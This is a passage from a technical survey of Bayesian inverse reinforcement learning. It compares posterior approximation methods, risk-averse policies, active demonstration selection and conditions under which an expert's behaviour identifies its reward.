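The earlier example of an agent choosing between two states illustrates the uncertainty that GPIRL leaves out. The agent chose state 1 in 8 of 10 trials, which made 0.897 the most probable difference between the two rewards. A Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty about this difference from the curvature of the log posterior at its peak. The log-likelihood contributes a curvature of 10p(1 − p) = 2.06, where p = 0.71 is the predicted chance of choosing state 1. The prior contributes 1, the inverse of its variance. The difference therefore has a posterior variance of 1 / 3.06 = 0.327, compared with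 a prior variance of 1.

The approximation is good here. Numerical integration, which is easy with one unknown, gives a posterior mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.34.

The sum of the two rewards has a prior variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. This variance stays the same however often the agent chooses, because the choices depend only on the difference between the rewards. The reward of state 1 is half the sum plus half the difference, so its posterior variance is (3 + 0.327) / 4 = 0.832. The choices therefore show fairly clearly which state is better, but not how good either one is. After observing them, there is a 6% probability that state 1 is worse than state 2, and a 31% probability that the reward of state 1 is negative.

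For state 3, which the agent never had the chance to pick, the variance depends on what the learner takes into account:

| Treatment of state 3 | Variance of its reward |
|---|---|
| GPIRL's zero-variance approximation | 0 |
| Interpolation only, with both inducing rewards treated as known | 0.587 |
| Interpolation plus uncertainty about the inducing rewards | 0.832 |
| Prior, before any demonstrations | 1 |

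Ten observed choices reduce the variance by only 17%, whereas the interpolation formula implies a reduction of 41%. More data would not help much. If the agent had chosen state 1 in 80 of 100 trials, the variance of the reward difference would fall to 0.056, but the variance of state 3's reward would fall only to 0.764. That variance cannot go below 0.75 however many choices are observed, because the choices give no information about the sum of the rewards.

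### Fuller posteriors and what they cost

In GPIRL, a Laplace approximation would require the second derivative of the objective for every pair of inducing rewards. With 64 inducing points, that is 2,080 distinct second derivatives, each of which depends on how the soft values change with the reward. The learner would have to calculate them only once, after finding the objective's peak.

A Laplace approximation has the disadvantage of describing only one peak of the posterior. In the earlier example of a road that forks towards two towns, the MAP estimate gave one town a reward of 2.8 and the other 0.2, although the data did not distinguish them. A Laplace approximation around this peak places the opposite assignment more than three standard deviations away, even though it is equally probable. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the posterior mean because a MAP estimate is less representative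 when the posterior has several peaks. In the example, the mean gives both towns the same reward.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws sample rewards from the posterior, so it can represent distributions that are lopsided or have several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm repeatedly proposes a small change to the current reward function. It accepts any change that raises the posterior density, and accepts other changes with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old one. In the long run, the chain visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability.

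Each proposal changes the Q-values, so PolicyWalk must check whether the optimal policy has changed and update it if so. Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior, the number of steps the sampler needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states. But their proof requires the maximum reward to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of states. With a fixed rationality coefficient, the expert in a large MDP would then act almost at random, so the guarantee doesn't cover the most important case, an expert who reliably chooses good actions.

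Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid repeated planning by sampling Q-values instead of rewards. Their method, ValueWalk, recovers the reward from each sample with one calculation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state. The prior is still a distribution over rewards, so ValueWalk multiplies the prior density by a determinant that corrects for the change of variables. The calculation is differentiable, so the sampler can use gradients to make large moves that it will probably accept.

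Successive MCMC samples resemble each other, so Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective sample, meaning the time needed to gain as much information as one independent sample would provide. They also tested a version of PolicyWalk with the same gradient-based sampler:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 s | 9.0 s | 246 s |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 s | 4.2 s | 18.4 s |
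| ValueWalk | 0.20 s | 0.71 s | 0.77 s |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as the original. The better sampler accounts for a factor of 13 and the switch to Q-values for the remaining factor of 24. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems, taking between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart.

Variational inference is faster because it fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced a variational method called AVRIL, which took 1 to 5 minutes on the same control tasks. One neural network returns a mean and variance for each reward, and another returns Q-values. AVRIL trains them together to predict the expert's actions, keep the reward distribution close to the prior, and make the rewards agree with the Q-values.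 On intensive-care records, it predicted decisions about ventilators and antibiotics about as well as or better than the other methods tested, but this doesn't show whether its reward variances are accurate.

AVRIL's variances have a basic flaw because the method learns only one set of Q-values, and the equation above allows only one reward for each set. The variances therefore depend mainly on how heavily the designer weights agreement between rewards and Q-values. In a 3 by 3 grid where the true posterior had standard deviations between 40 and 64, a weight of 0.2 produced standard deviations below 0.2 in five of the nine states. A weight of 0.5 reduced nearly all the standard deviations to almost zero, and a weight of 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

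Chan and van der Schaar showed that AVRIL's standard deviation for the reward on a gridworld was high in states the expert had not visited. This is because AVRIL updates rewards only at states in the demonstrations. A full posterior would also reflect what the expert avoids. In another small grid, the expert walked around an obstacle with a reward of −30, but AVRIL's reward estimate for the obstacle was no lower than for most other states. Bajgar and colleagues fixed this by giving AVRIL the transition probabilities.

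### A Gaussian process over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, presents QVIRL, a method that combines the speed of variational inference with estimates of uncertainty about the Q-values. QVIRL uses a GP to describe the posterior over optimal Q-values, whereas GPIRL uses a GP as a prior over rewards.

A neural network takes a state and an action and returns the mean and standard deviation of the Q-value, together with a short list of learned features. A kernel computes the correlation between any two Q-values from these features. The correlations are essential because the expert's choices reveal differences between Q-values much better than the Q-values themselves, as in the two-state example.

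QVIRL then recovers the rewards with the same equation as ValueWalk. The difficulty is the maximum, because the larger of two Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961, which replaces the maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For two Q-values with means μ₁ and μ₂, let ω be the standard deviation of their difference and ν = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ω. The mean of the maximum is

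μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard Gaussian. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. With more actions, QVIRL takes the maximum of the first two, then of that result and the third, and so on. The reward is now a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too.

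Using only the action with the highest mean is simpler, but in this example it gives the next state a value of 0 instead of 0.56, so the learner overestimates the reward of the action that leads there.

To calculate the likelihood, QVIRL averages the probability of each recorded action over the uncertain Q-values. For two actions, the approximate chance of the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−βm / √(1 + 3β²v / π²)))

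Here β is the rationality coefficient, and m and v are the mean and variance of the difference in Q-values. With β = 1 and m = 1, the chance is 73% if the difference is known exactly (v = 0) and 62% if v = 10. Training maximises the log-likelihood minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting reward distribution and the prior.

QVIRL, PolicyWalk, ValueWalk and AVRIL assume a Boltzmann-rational expert rather than an entropy-regularised one, so their results don't directly show how uncertain GPIRL's rewards are. For GPIRL's expert, the maximum in the reward equation would become a soft maximum. ValueWalk could calculate this exactly, but QVIRL would need a different approximation. Dilkas's variational method keeps GPIRL's expert but has to solve the planning problem for many sampled rewards.

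QVIRL uses point estimates or fixed values for the hyperparameters of its prior, so it leaves out hyperparameter uncertainty, as GPIRL does.

### How accurate the posteriors are

The main test of QVIRL used 100 random 8 by 8 gridworlds. The learner received five demonstrations of five steps each, and ValueWalk's samples stood in for the true posterior.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
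| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

AVRIL is clearly overconfident, even though the researchers chose its weight to bring it as close as possible to ValueWalk on separate gridworlds.

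QVIRL's 90% coverage is weak evidence that it approximates the posterior well. The researchers drew the true rewards from the learner's prior, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations would also achieve 90%, with an average log density of about −2.52, only slightly worse than QVIRL's. The distance between QVIRL's distribution and ValueWalk's is better evidence. The learner also knew the expert's exact model and rationality coefficient, so the test measures the quality of the approximation, not whether the intervals would hold for a human expert.

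On larger problems there is no reference posterior, so the evidence comes from performance. In a lunar landing simulation and a highway simulation, QVIRL reached expert-like returns with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. On two Atari games, it learned from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations:

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
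| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions directly, and IQ-Learn finds a single set of soft Q-values. QVIRL does about as well as IQ-Learn and also gives a distribution over rewards.

These scores do not show that the distribution is accurate. QVIRL gave held-out expert actions an average log-likelihood of −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders, much higher than the other methods did. But each game has six actions, so giving each action equal probability would score −1.79. If the reported figures are also averages per action, as in the other experiments, QVIRL is still overconfident on these games.

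### Cautious policies

Finding the policy with the highest expected return doesn't require the variance of the reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. This holds because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward.

The variance matters when bad outcomes deserve extra weight. Suppose a delivery robot can cross an unfamiliar surface or take a detour known to be worth 0.5. Of 20 rewards sampled from the posterior, 19 make the crossing worth 2 and one makes it worth −20. Crossing is worth 0.9 on average, so a risk-neutral robot crosses.

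Value at risk, a common measure of risk, is the return that a policy reaches or exceeds with a given probability. At 95%, it is 2 for the crossing, so it doesn't reflect the possible disaster at all. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the worst cases. Over the worst 5%, it is −20 for the crossing. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) maximise a weighted average of expected return and CVaR. The robot then crosses only if the expected return has a weight above 98%.

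Brown and colleagues let the user choose this weight, since a car that detects a strange object on the road should be more careful than a vacuum cleaner that encounters a new floor pattern. Too much caution also causes problems, such as a car never merging onto a busy motorway. With a finite set of sampled rewards, a computer can find the best policy efficiently by linear programming, whereas maximising value at risk is far harder.

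A CVaR of total returns can be misleading in IRL. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect which policy is best, but the learner is often very uncertain about this constant, so the worst samples may simply be those where it is low. Brown and colleagues also offer a version that measures each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's, which cancels the constant.

The gridworld test of QVIRL included cautious policies that maximise the average return in the worst 10% of cases. The table gives returns under the true reward, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior.

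| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, risk-neutral | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, risk-neutral | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, risk-neutral | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's risk-neutral policy performs almost as well as ValueWalk's. Making QVIRL's policy cautious lowers its average return by 16.8 points and raises its return in the worst cases by only 0.7, a gain well within the margin of error. This suggests that QVIRL represents the centre of the posterior better than its extremes. Even with ValueWalk's more accurate posterior, caution raises the worst-case return by only 2.2 points.

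The policy that is optimal under the true reward does badly in the worst cases because it enters states the expert never visited, where the posterior allows for very low rewards. A cautious learner avoids such states whether or not they are bad.

### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner that can ask for more demonstrations can use its uncertainty about the reward to choose where they start. For example, it could put a driver into a particular traffic situation in a simulator and record what the driver does.

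How hard the expert's actions are to predict is an intuitive but unreliable guide to the learner's uncertainty, because the expert acts partly at random. In the two-state example, suppose the learner has seen so many trials that it knows the expert chooses state 1 exactly 80% of the time. The next choice still has an entropy of 0.50, but the learner would learn nothing from observing it.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a rule can prevent learning altogether. Its gridworld has a "jail", a state that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses among them at random. A published rule based on the entropy of actions selected the jail as the starting state for every demonstration, so the learner learned nothing useful.

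Bajgar and colleagues instead choose the starting state from which a demonstration would provide the most information, averaged over what the expert might do. Their first rule, Reward-EIG, measures information about the reward itself. It can waste demonstrations on determining how bad a state is when the learner already has enough information to avoid it.

Their second rule, PAC-EIG, targets information about mistakes in the learner's current policy, specifically whether each alternative action in each state is no better than the policy's action, slightly better, or better by at least ε(1 − γ). If the policy loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step, its total loss stays below ε. The aim is a policy whose loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

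They proved that PAC-EIG reaches this aim. Until it does, some state has at least a δ / |S| chance of a serious mistake, where |S| is the number of states. Observing the expert there provides at least a fixed minimum of information on average, and the learner's initial uncertainty is finite. With |A| actions and rationality coefficient β, the expected number of single-action queries is at most

4h |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

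where h, the initial uncertainty, is at most log 3 × |S| |A| (|A| − 1).

The bound is far too loose to predict how many queries a learner needs. For 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about nine trillion queries. In an experiment on a 10 by 10 grid with the same β, ε and δ, a variant of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to mistakes in states the policy visits often reached the target within 50. It clearly outperformed the other rules because the agent could start from only two states, which made much of the grid irrelevant. Unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, an older rule that queries the expert where the current policy risks losing the most.

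On an 8 by 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, both new rules did about as well as ActiveVaR and better than the other older rules. The choice between learning the reward and improving the policy therefore matters mainly when some states are unimportant.

Active learning also tests whether a posterior is good enough to use. When demonstrations on random gridworlds were chosen with Reward-EIG, QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten queries. In the lunar landing simulation, QVIRL learned much faster with either Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR than from randomly chosen starting states. In all these experiments, the expert was simulated and followed the model the learner assumed.

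### Variance far from the demonstrations

Cautious policies and active learning both depend on the variance of the inferred reward in unfamiliar states, where the expert's behaviour affects it least. Far from every inducing point, GPIRL's interpolation variance is the prior variance β. This variance doesn't depend on the inducing rewards anywhere, so the expert's actions can change it only through the hyperparameters.

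The relevance weights matter as much as β. Suppose we know the reward at one point in feature space exactly and predict the reward at another point that differs by one unit in a single feature. With β = 1, the variance of the prediction is 0.22 if that feature's weight is 0.25, 0.63 if it is 1, and 0.98 if it is 4.

In the two-state example, quadrupling all the prior variances and covariances increases the variance of the observed difference from 0.33 to 0.49. The variance of the unseen third state's reward rises much more, from 0.83 to 3.12, because the ten choices constrain the difference but barely constrain the third reward.

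GPIRL's β is also partly an artefact of the algorithm, because its hyperparameter prior favours a larger variance when inducing points have similar features. Choosing inducing points with more similar features can therefore make the inferred reward seem less certain in states the expert never visited.

QVIRL has similar problems. For the lunar lander, the researchers started the prior standard deviation at 50 to match the size of the game's rewards, and training then adjusted it. For Atari, they chose a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mixture of image kernels by hand and kept both fixed. QVIRL also fits its posterior only at the states it receives during training, so the researchers recommend adding states that the expert did not visit, for example from trial runs of the learned policy.

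The choice of prior determines how strongly a cautious policy avoids unfamiliar states. If an unfamiliar state has an expected reward of 0, the average over the worst 5% of cases is −2.1 with a prior variance of 1 and −4.1 with a variance of 4. The learner with the larger variance will give up twice as much reward to avoid that state, even if both learners watched the same expert.

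## Which rewards behaviour can identify

Even if a learner knows the expert's policy exactly, many rewards are consistent with it. For an entropy-regularised expert, a short formula describes all of them.

### The set of consistent rewards

Suppose the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, so that r(s, a) replaces r(s) in the equation for Q. Let π be any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and let v be any function of the state. Cao and colleagues proved that exactly one reward makes π the entropy-regularised policy and v its soft value:

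r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

This is the only reward for which π is optimal and the value function is v. Rearranging the formula for the policy gives Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s), and Q(s, a) also equals r(s, a) plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting V = v and solving for r(s, a) gives the formula above.

To check that this reward works, put it into the equation for Q and try v as the value function. The terms for the next state cancel, which leaves Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The soft value is then

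λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the soft equations. These have only one solution, so v is the soft value, and the policy is exp((Q − v) / λ), which equals π.

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The n numbers left free, one for each state, are the values of v. On a 32 by 32 grid with five actions, knowing the policy perfectly would leave 1,024 of the 5,120 numbers undetermined.

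In state s, the terms in v add v(s) to the expert's reward and subtract the discounted average of v in the next state. The next state's reward then includes its own value of v, which, after discounting, cancels the subtracted term on average. Over a whole path, only the starting state's v remains on average, and the expert's choices cannot affect it.

### Two states with the same behaviour

An agent moves between two states, A and B. In each it can stay or switch to the other, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and it chooses each action half the time. A constant reward explains this behaviour. So does the reward that the formula gives for v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0:

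| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| In A | −0.593 | 0.307 |
| In B | −0.693 | −1.593 |

An agent with this reward gains 0.9 by switching from A instead of staying, but it arrives in a state whose soft value is lower by 1, which discounting reduces to a loss of 0.9. The two effects cancel, and the same happens in reverse in B.

The rewards predict different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose switching from A stops working, so that both actions leave the agent in A. Under the constant reward, the agent still chooses "switch" half the time. Under the reward in the table, "switch" earns 0.9 more and no longer leads to lower rewards later, so the agent chooses it 71% of the time. With other choices of v, this figure is 94% if v(A) exceeds v(B) by 3, and 6% if v(A) is lower by 3. Every prediction strictly between 0 and 100% is consistent with the original behaviour.

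The problem is worse if the reward can also depend on the next state, as Skalse and Abate allow. In the original environment, switching from A never leaves the agent in A, so behaviour there provides no evidence about the reward for that outcome.

Cao and colleagues showed the ambiguity on a random MDP with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the learner the exact policy and transition probabilities and fitted a reward from each of six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward.

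### Rewards that depend only on the state

The theorem seems to contradict the claim by Levine and colleagues that a complete stochastic policy uniquely determines the reward. But GPIRL's rewards depend only on the state, and this restriction can remove the freedom in v. In the example, staying in A and switching from A must now have the same reward, so

log π(stay | A) − 0.9 v(A) = log π(switch | A) − 0.9 v(B)

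If both actions have a probability of 50%, v(A) must equal v(B) and the reward must be constant, so the reward in the table above is no longer allowed.

The restriction to state-only rewards also rules out most policies. The equation for B has the same form as the one for A, and together they require the agent to stay in A with the same probability as it switches from B. An agent that does each 80% of the time meets this condition, and its reward must be higher in A by log 4 / 0.9, or 1.54. An agent that stays 80% of the time in both states does not meet it, because it prefers staying to switching whichever state it is in. A learner that knows the policy can therefore test whether any state-only reward explains it.

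For a general MDP, choose any action a₀ for comparison. Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward exists if and only if some v satisfies

λ log (π(a | s) / π(a₀ | s)) = γ Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a₀)] v(s′)

for every state and action. The reward is then unique up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only ones with the same expected next value under every action. In other words, behaviour reveals how the expert compares the places its actions lead to, and these comparisons must connect all the states.

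Identifiability is easy to check when actions have deterministic outcomes. Two states are linked if the expert can reach both in one step from the same state, and the reward is identifiable if chains of these links connect all the states. The corridor with the charger meets this condition because cell 1 leads to cells 1 and 2, and cell 2 leads to cells 1 and 3. The same test applies to random outcomes if, in every state, the actions have as many linearly independent outcome distributions as there are possible next states. Objectworld meets this requirement, and its "stay" action links each cell to its neighbours, so perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would determine the reward of every cell up to a constant.

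The condition can fail in several ways:

- On a ring of four cells where a robot must move one cell left or right at every step, the robot alternates between odd and even cells whatever it does. Adding 5 to the reward of both odd cells doesn't change its behaviour.
- If a machine at the entrance to a car park sends each driver to one of two levels at random, and there is no other way in, a driver's choices reveal at most the average value of the two levels.
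- The weather changes in the same way whatever a driver does, so a dislike of rain as such has no effect on the driver's choices.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of the weather example for rewards that can depend on the action. If part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the actions, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant.

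The uniqueness claim originally referred to a different kind of problem. Levine and colleagues cite *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010), in which the expert directly chooses the probabilities of the next states instead of choosing among actions. The expert incurs a state cost plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its chosen probabilities and the uncontrolled ones. The best probability for each next state is proportional to the uncontrolled probability times exp(−v), where v is the future cost from that state. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore gives differences in v, and the state cost follows from v.

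Dvijotham and Todorov also showed that Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method solves this problem when the uncontrolled probabilities are uniform. An ordinary MDP with state-only rewards takes the same form if every state has the same number of actions and each action leads with certainty to a different state. Even then, the comparisons must link all the states, and on the ring of four cells they don't, because dividing the probabilities never compares an odd cell with an even one.

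The remaining constant does not affect behaviour as long as the task continues indefinitely. But it matters if a new environment lets a robot switch itself off and receive zero reward from then on. The robot will usually switch itself off if all its rewards are strongly negative, and rarely if they are strongly positive. Demonstrations from an environment without an off switch would look the same in both cases.

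### What a Gaussian process does with unlimited data

A designer may want the reward to depend on actions, for example to represent the fuel a driver uses by accelerating. The kernel then compares state-action pairs, and the prior for the list of all nk rewards is N(0, K). Let ℓ be the list of all the values λ log π(a | s), and let B be the matrix that turns v into the list of all the values v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′). The consistent rewards are then

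r = ℓ + Bv

This is an n-dimensional flat set, like a line or a plane. The matrix B does not depend on the policy, so the sets for different policies are parallel. Demonstrations provide evidence about which set contains the reward, but not about where in that set it lies.

As the data grow without limit, the posterior becomes the prior conditioned on a single set. Its density is proportional to exp(−½ (ℓ + Bv)ᵀ K⁻¹ (ℓ + Bv)), which is Gaussian in v. The reward therefore has a Gaussian distribution with

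mean = ℓ − B (BᵀK⁻¹B)⁻¹ BᵀK⁻¹ℓ

covariance = B (BᵀK⁻¹B)⁻¹ Bᵀ

The posterior mean is also the MAP estimate. Of the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, it has the lowest penalty rᵀK⁻¹r, so the kernel determines which of them is selected. The posterior covariance depends on the kernel, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not on the expert's behaviour, and further data does not reduce it.

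Take the agent that stays in A and switches from B 80% of the time. Let each of the four rewards have a prior variance of 1, with no correlation between the states. The designer still has to decide how closely the rewards of the two actions in the same state are correlated. The table shows the posterior after unlimited data and what it implies if switching from A stops working:

| Prior correlation between actions | Mean reward, stay in A | Mean reward, switch from A | Predicted choice of "switch" | 95% range |
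|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | −0.04 | 32% | 11–63% |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 48% | 34–63% |
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 50% | 45–55% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 50% | none |

The mean rewards in B are the same numbers with the opposite sign. The prediction uses the mean reward, and the range comes from the remaining uncertainty about the difference between the two actions in A.

All four learners have the same unlimited evidence and fit it equally well. The learner with a correlation of 0.99 gives much narrower ranges for the new environment only because its prior almost rules out rewards that depend on the action. GPIRL corresponds to the last row. If the agent does prefer staying put, the narrow ranges are wrong.

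The demonstrations can favour one kernel over another only according to how well each predicts the part of the reward that behaviour determines. Even with a kernel learned from the data, the uncertainty about the rest of the reward therefore still comes from the kernel's form.

### Experts with other discount factors or environments

A single policy reflects immediate and future rewards together, so a learner can gain information by observing an agent that weights the future differently. For example, a second agent might have the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. If the reward is constant, this agent also switches half the time. If the reward is instead the one with v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0, switching from A still gains 0.9 immediately but loses only 0.5 later, so the second agent switches from A 60% of the time and from B 40% of the time.

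Cao and colleagues proved that the policies of two entropy-regularised experts with the same reward identify that reward up to a constant, provided that the experts' environments or discount factors differ in a suitable way. A change to the reward leaves both policies the same only if it can be written as v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for each expert, with that expert's own γ, T and v. The experts differ suitably if only constant changes can be written this way for both. When Cao and colleagues added a policy with a discount factor of 0.25 to the original one with 0.95, the learner recovered the true reward of their random MDP up to a constant from all six starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

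Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into a test a computer can run. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it has 2n − 1 linearly independent columns.

They also found that if the two experts differ only in their discount factors, the requirement is the same as for identifying a state-only reward from one expert. Suppose a change to the reward affects neither expert's behaviour, so that v − γ₁T_a v = w − γ₂T_a w for every action a. Then v − w = T_a(γ₁v − γ₂w), so γ₁v − γ₂w has the same expected next value under every action. If only constant functions have this property, then γ₁v − γ₂w and v − w are both constant, and so is v. A second discount factor therefore doesn't help on the ring of four cells or with the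 weather.

Identifiability assumes that the policies are known exactly. In practice, the experts need to differ substantially. In the two-state example, distinguishing the two rewards by two standard errors takes about 100 observed choices in A if the second agent's discount factor is 0.5. If the discount factor is 0.89, the agent switches from A 50.25% of the time instead of 50%, and the same test takes about 160,000 choices. Estimating the transition probabilities adds another problem, because a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix.

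The learner may also not know the experts' discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, point out that doctors who take patients off ventilators at different speeds may share the same goal but plan over different periods. They show that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward explains all the experts' behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may be wrong.

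Both outcomes are possible in the two-state example. If the learner uses a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.5 for the second agent, the reward that fits both agents has v(A) = 0.67 instead of 1. A third agent with a known discount factor of 0.1 would switch from A 69% of the time, which requires v(A) = 1. No reward would then fit all three agents, which would reveal the mistake. In experiments with more than two experts, Yao and colleagues found that only a small set of discount factors allowed any consistent reward.

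A deadline can provide similar information from a single expert. At the last step, the expert has no future rewards to consider except any known final reward, so its action probabilities determine the differences between the actions' rewards. With the reward in the table for A and B and no final reward, an agent switches from A 71% of the time at its last step. Behaviour at earlier steps then shows how the states compare. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a fixed reward can be identified up to a constant in this way. If the outcome of every action is certain, it is enough that the expert can stay in its starting state and that the deadline allows at least one step more than it takes to reach the furthest state.

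Full identification is sometimes unnecessary. If the goal is only to predict behaviour in one new environment, the remaining ambiguity in the reward matters only if it affects behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that explains two experts also leads to an optimal policy in a third environment. The condition is that any change to the reward that leaves both experts' behaviour unchanged must also leave behaviour in the third environment unchanged.

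### Choosing one reward from the set

A learner with only one expert needs some other rule to choose a reward. GPIRL assumes that the reward depends only on the state, then uses the kernel to choose among the remaining rewards. Several recent methods make different assumptions.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank*, study tasks with a deadline in which the reward can change over time. This increases the ambiguity, because v can differ at every time step. They propose two ways to limit it. The first is to choose the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period until no single reward can explain the behaviour in it, and then starts a new one. They prove that the algorithm finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial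 time. The second is to explain the rewards at all time steps with as few features as possible, which they approximate with a convex problem.

The first rule suits a mouse that switches between a few objectives, but not one whose objectives change gradually as it learns. The rule also doesn't always determine a single reward, because several may explain the same period. The algorithm then picks one of them.

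Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the consistent reward with the smallest weighted average square. They estimate the policy from the demonstrations, then find v by solving linear equations. These are the equations for the Gaussian process mean above, with a diagonal matrix of weights in place of K⁻¹. The rule is therefore equivalent to using a Gaussian process prior under which the rewards are independent and those with larger weights have smaller variances.

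They proved that if the class of policies considered includes the expert's, the squared error of the estimate falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. But this error is measured against the least-squares reward, not the expert's true reward. For the agent that stays in A and switches from B 80% of the time, equal weights give the rewards in the first row of the table. If the agent's true reward depends only on the state, the estimate converges to a reward that predicts "switch" 32% of the time in the changed environment, when the correct figure is 50%.

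*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing approaches into three groups. Best-case methods plan with any consistent reward and rely on it being the right one. Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible loss, which requires a limit on the size of the rewards and is generally hard to compute. Average-case methods minimise the average loss under a prior, which amounts to planning with the average reward.

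They prefer the average but object to the usual uniform prior, which makes every reward equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. That prior makes some policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. In the two-state world with a discount factor close to 1, for example, one state is almost always better to stay in, and an optimal expert will accept a single bad step to reach it. The prior therefore gives almost no probability to an expert who stays in whichever state it starts in.

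Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the soft values and of the differences Q − V. For an entropy-regularised expert, each state's v can then lie anywhere between −C and C, independently of the other states, so its average is 0. The average reward, or centroid, is what remains of the formula when v = 0:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s)

This requires no planning and no knowledge of the transition probabilities. It also treats all sufficiently random policies equally, although this may not hold in a new environment.

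The centroid rewards the expert's usual actions wherever they lead. For the agent that stays in A 80% of the time, it still predicts "switch" 20% of the time after switching stops working. Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on grids where the arrow actions moved the agent opposite to their direction in the original environment, and found that the resulting policies tried to replay the expert's actions.

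If someone reverses the controls of the corridor robot, a planner that uses the centroid will keep pressing "right" and end up in cell 1, the farthest cell from the charger. A planner that uses a state-only reward would send the robot to the charger. That is the better prediction if the expert wanted to charge, but the original behaviour fits equally well with an expert who liked pressing "right" in some cells more than in others.

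## When the expert does not fit the model

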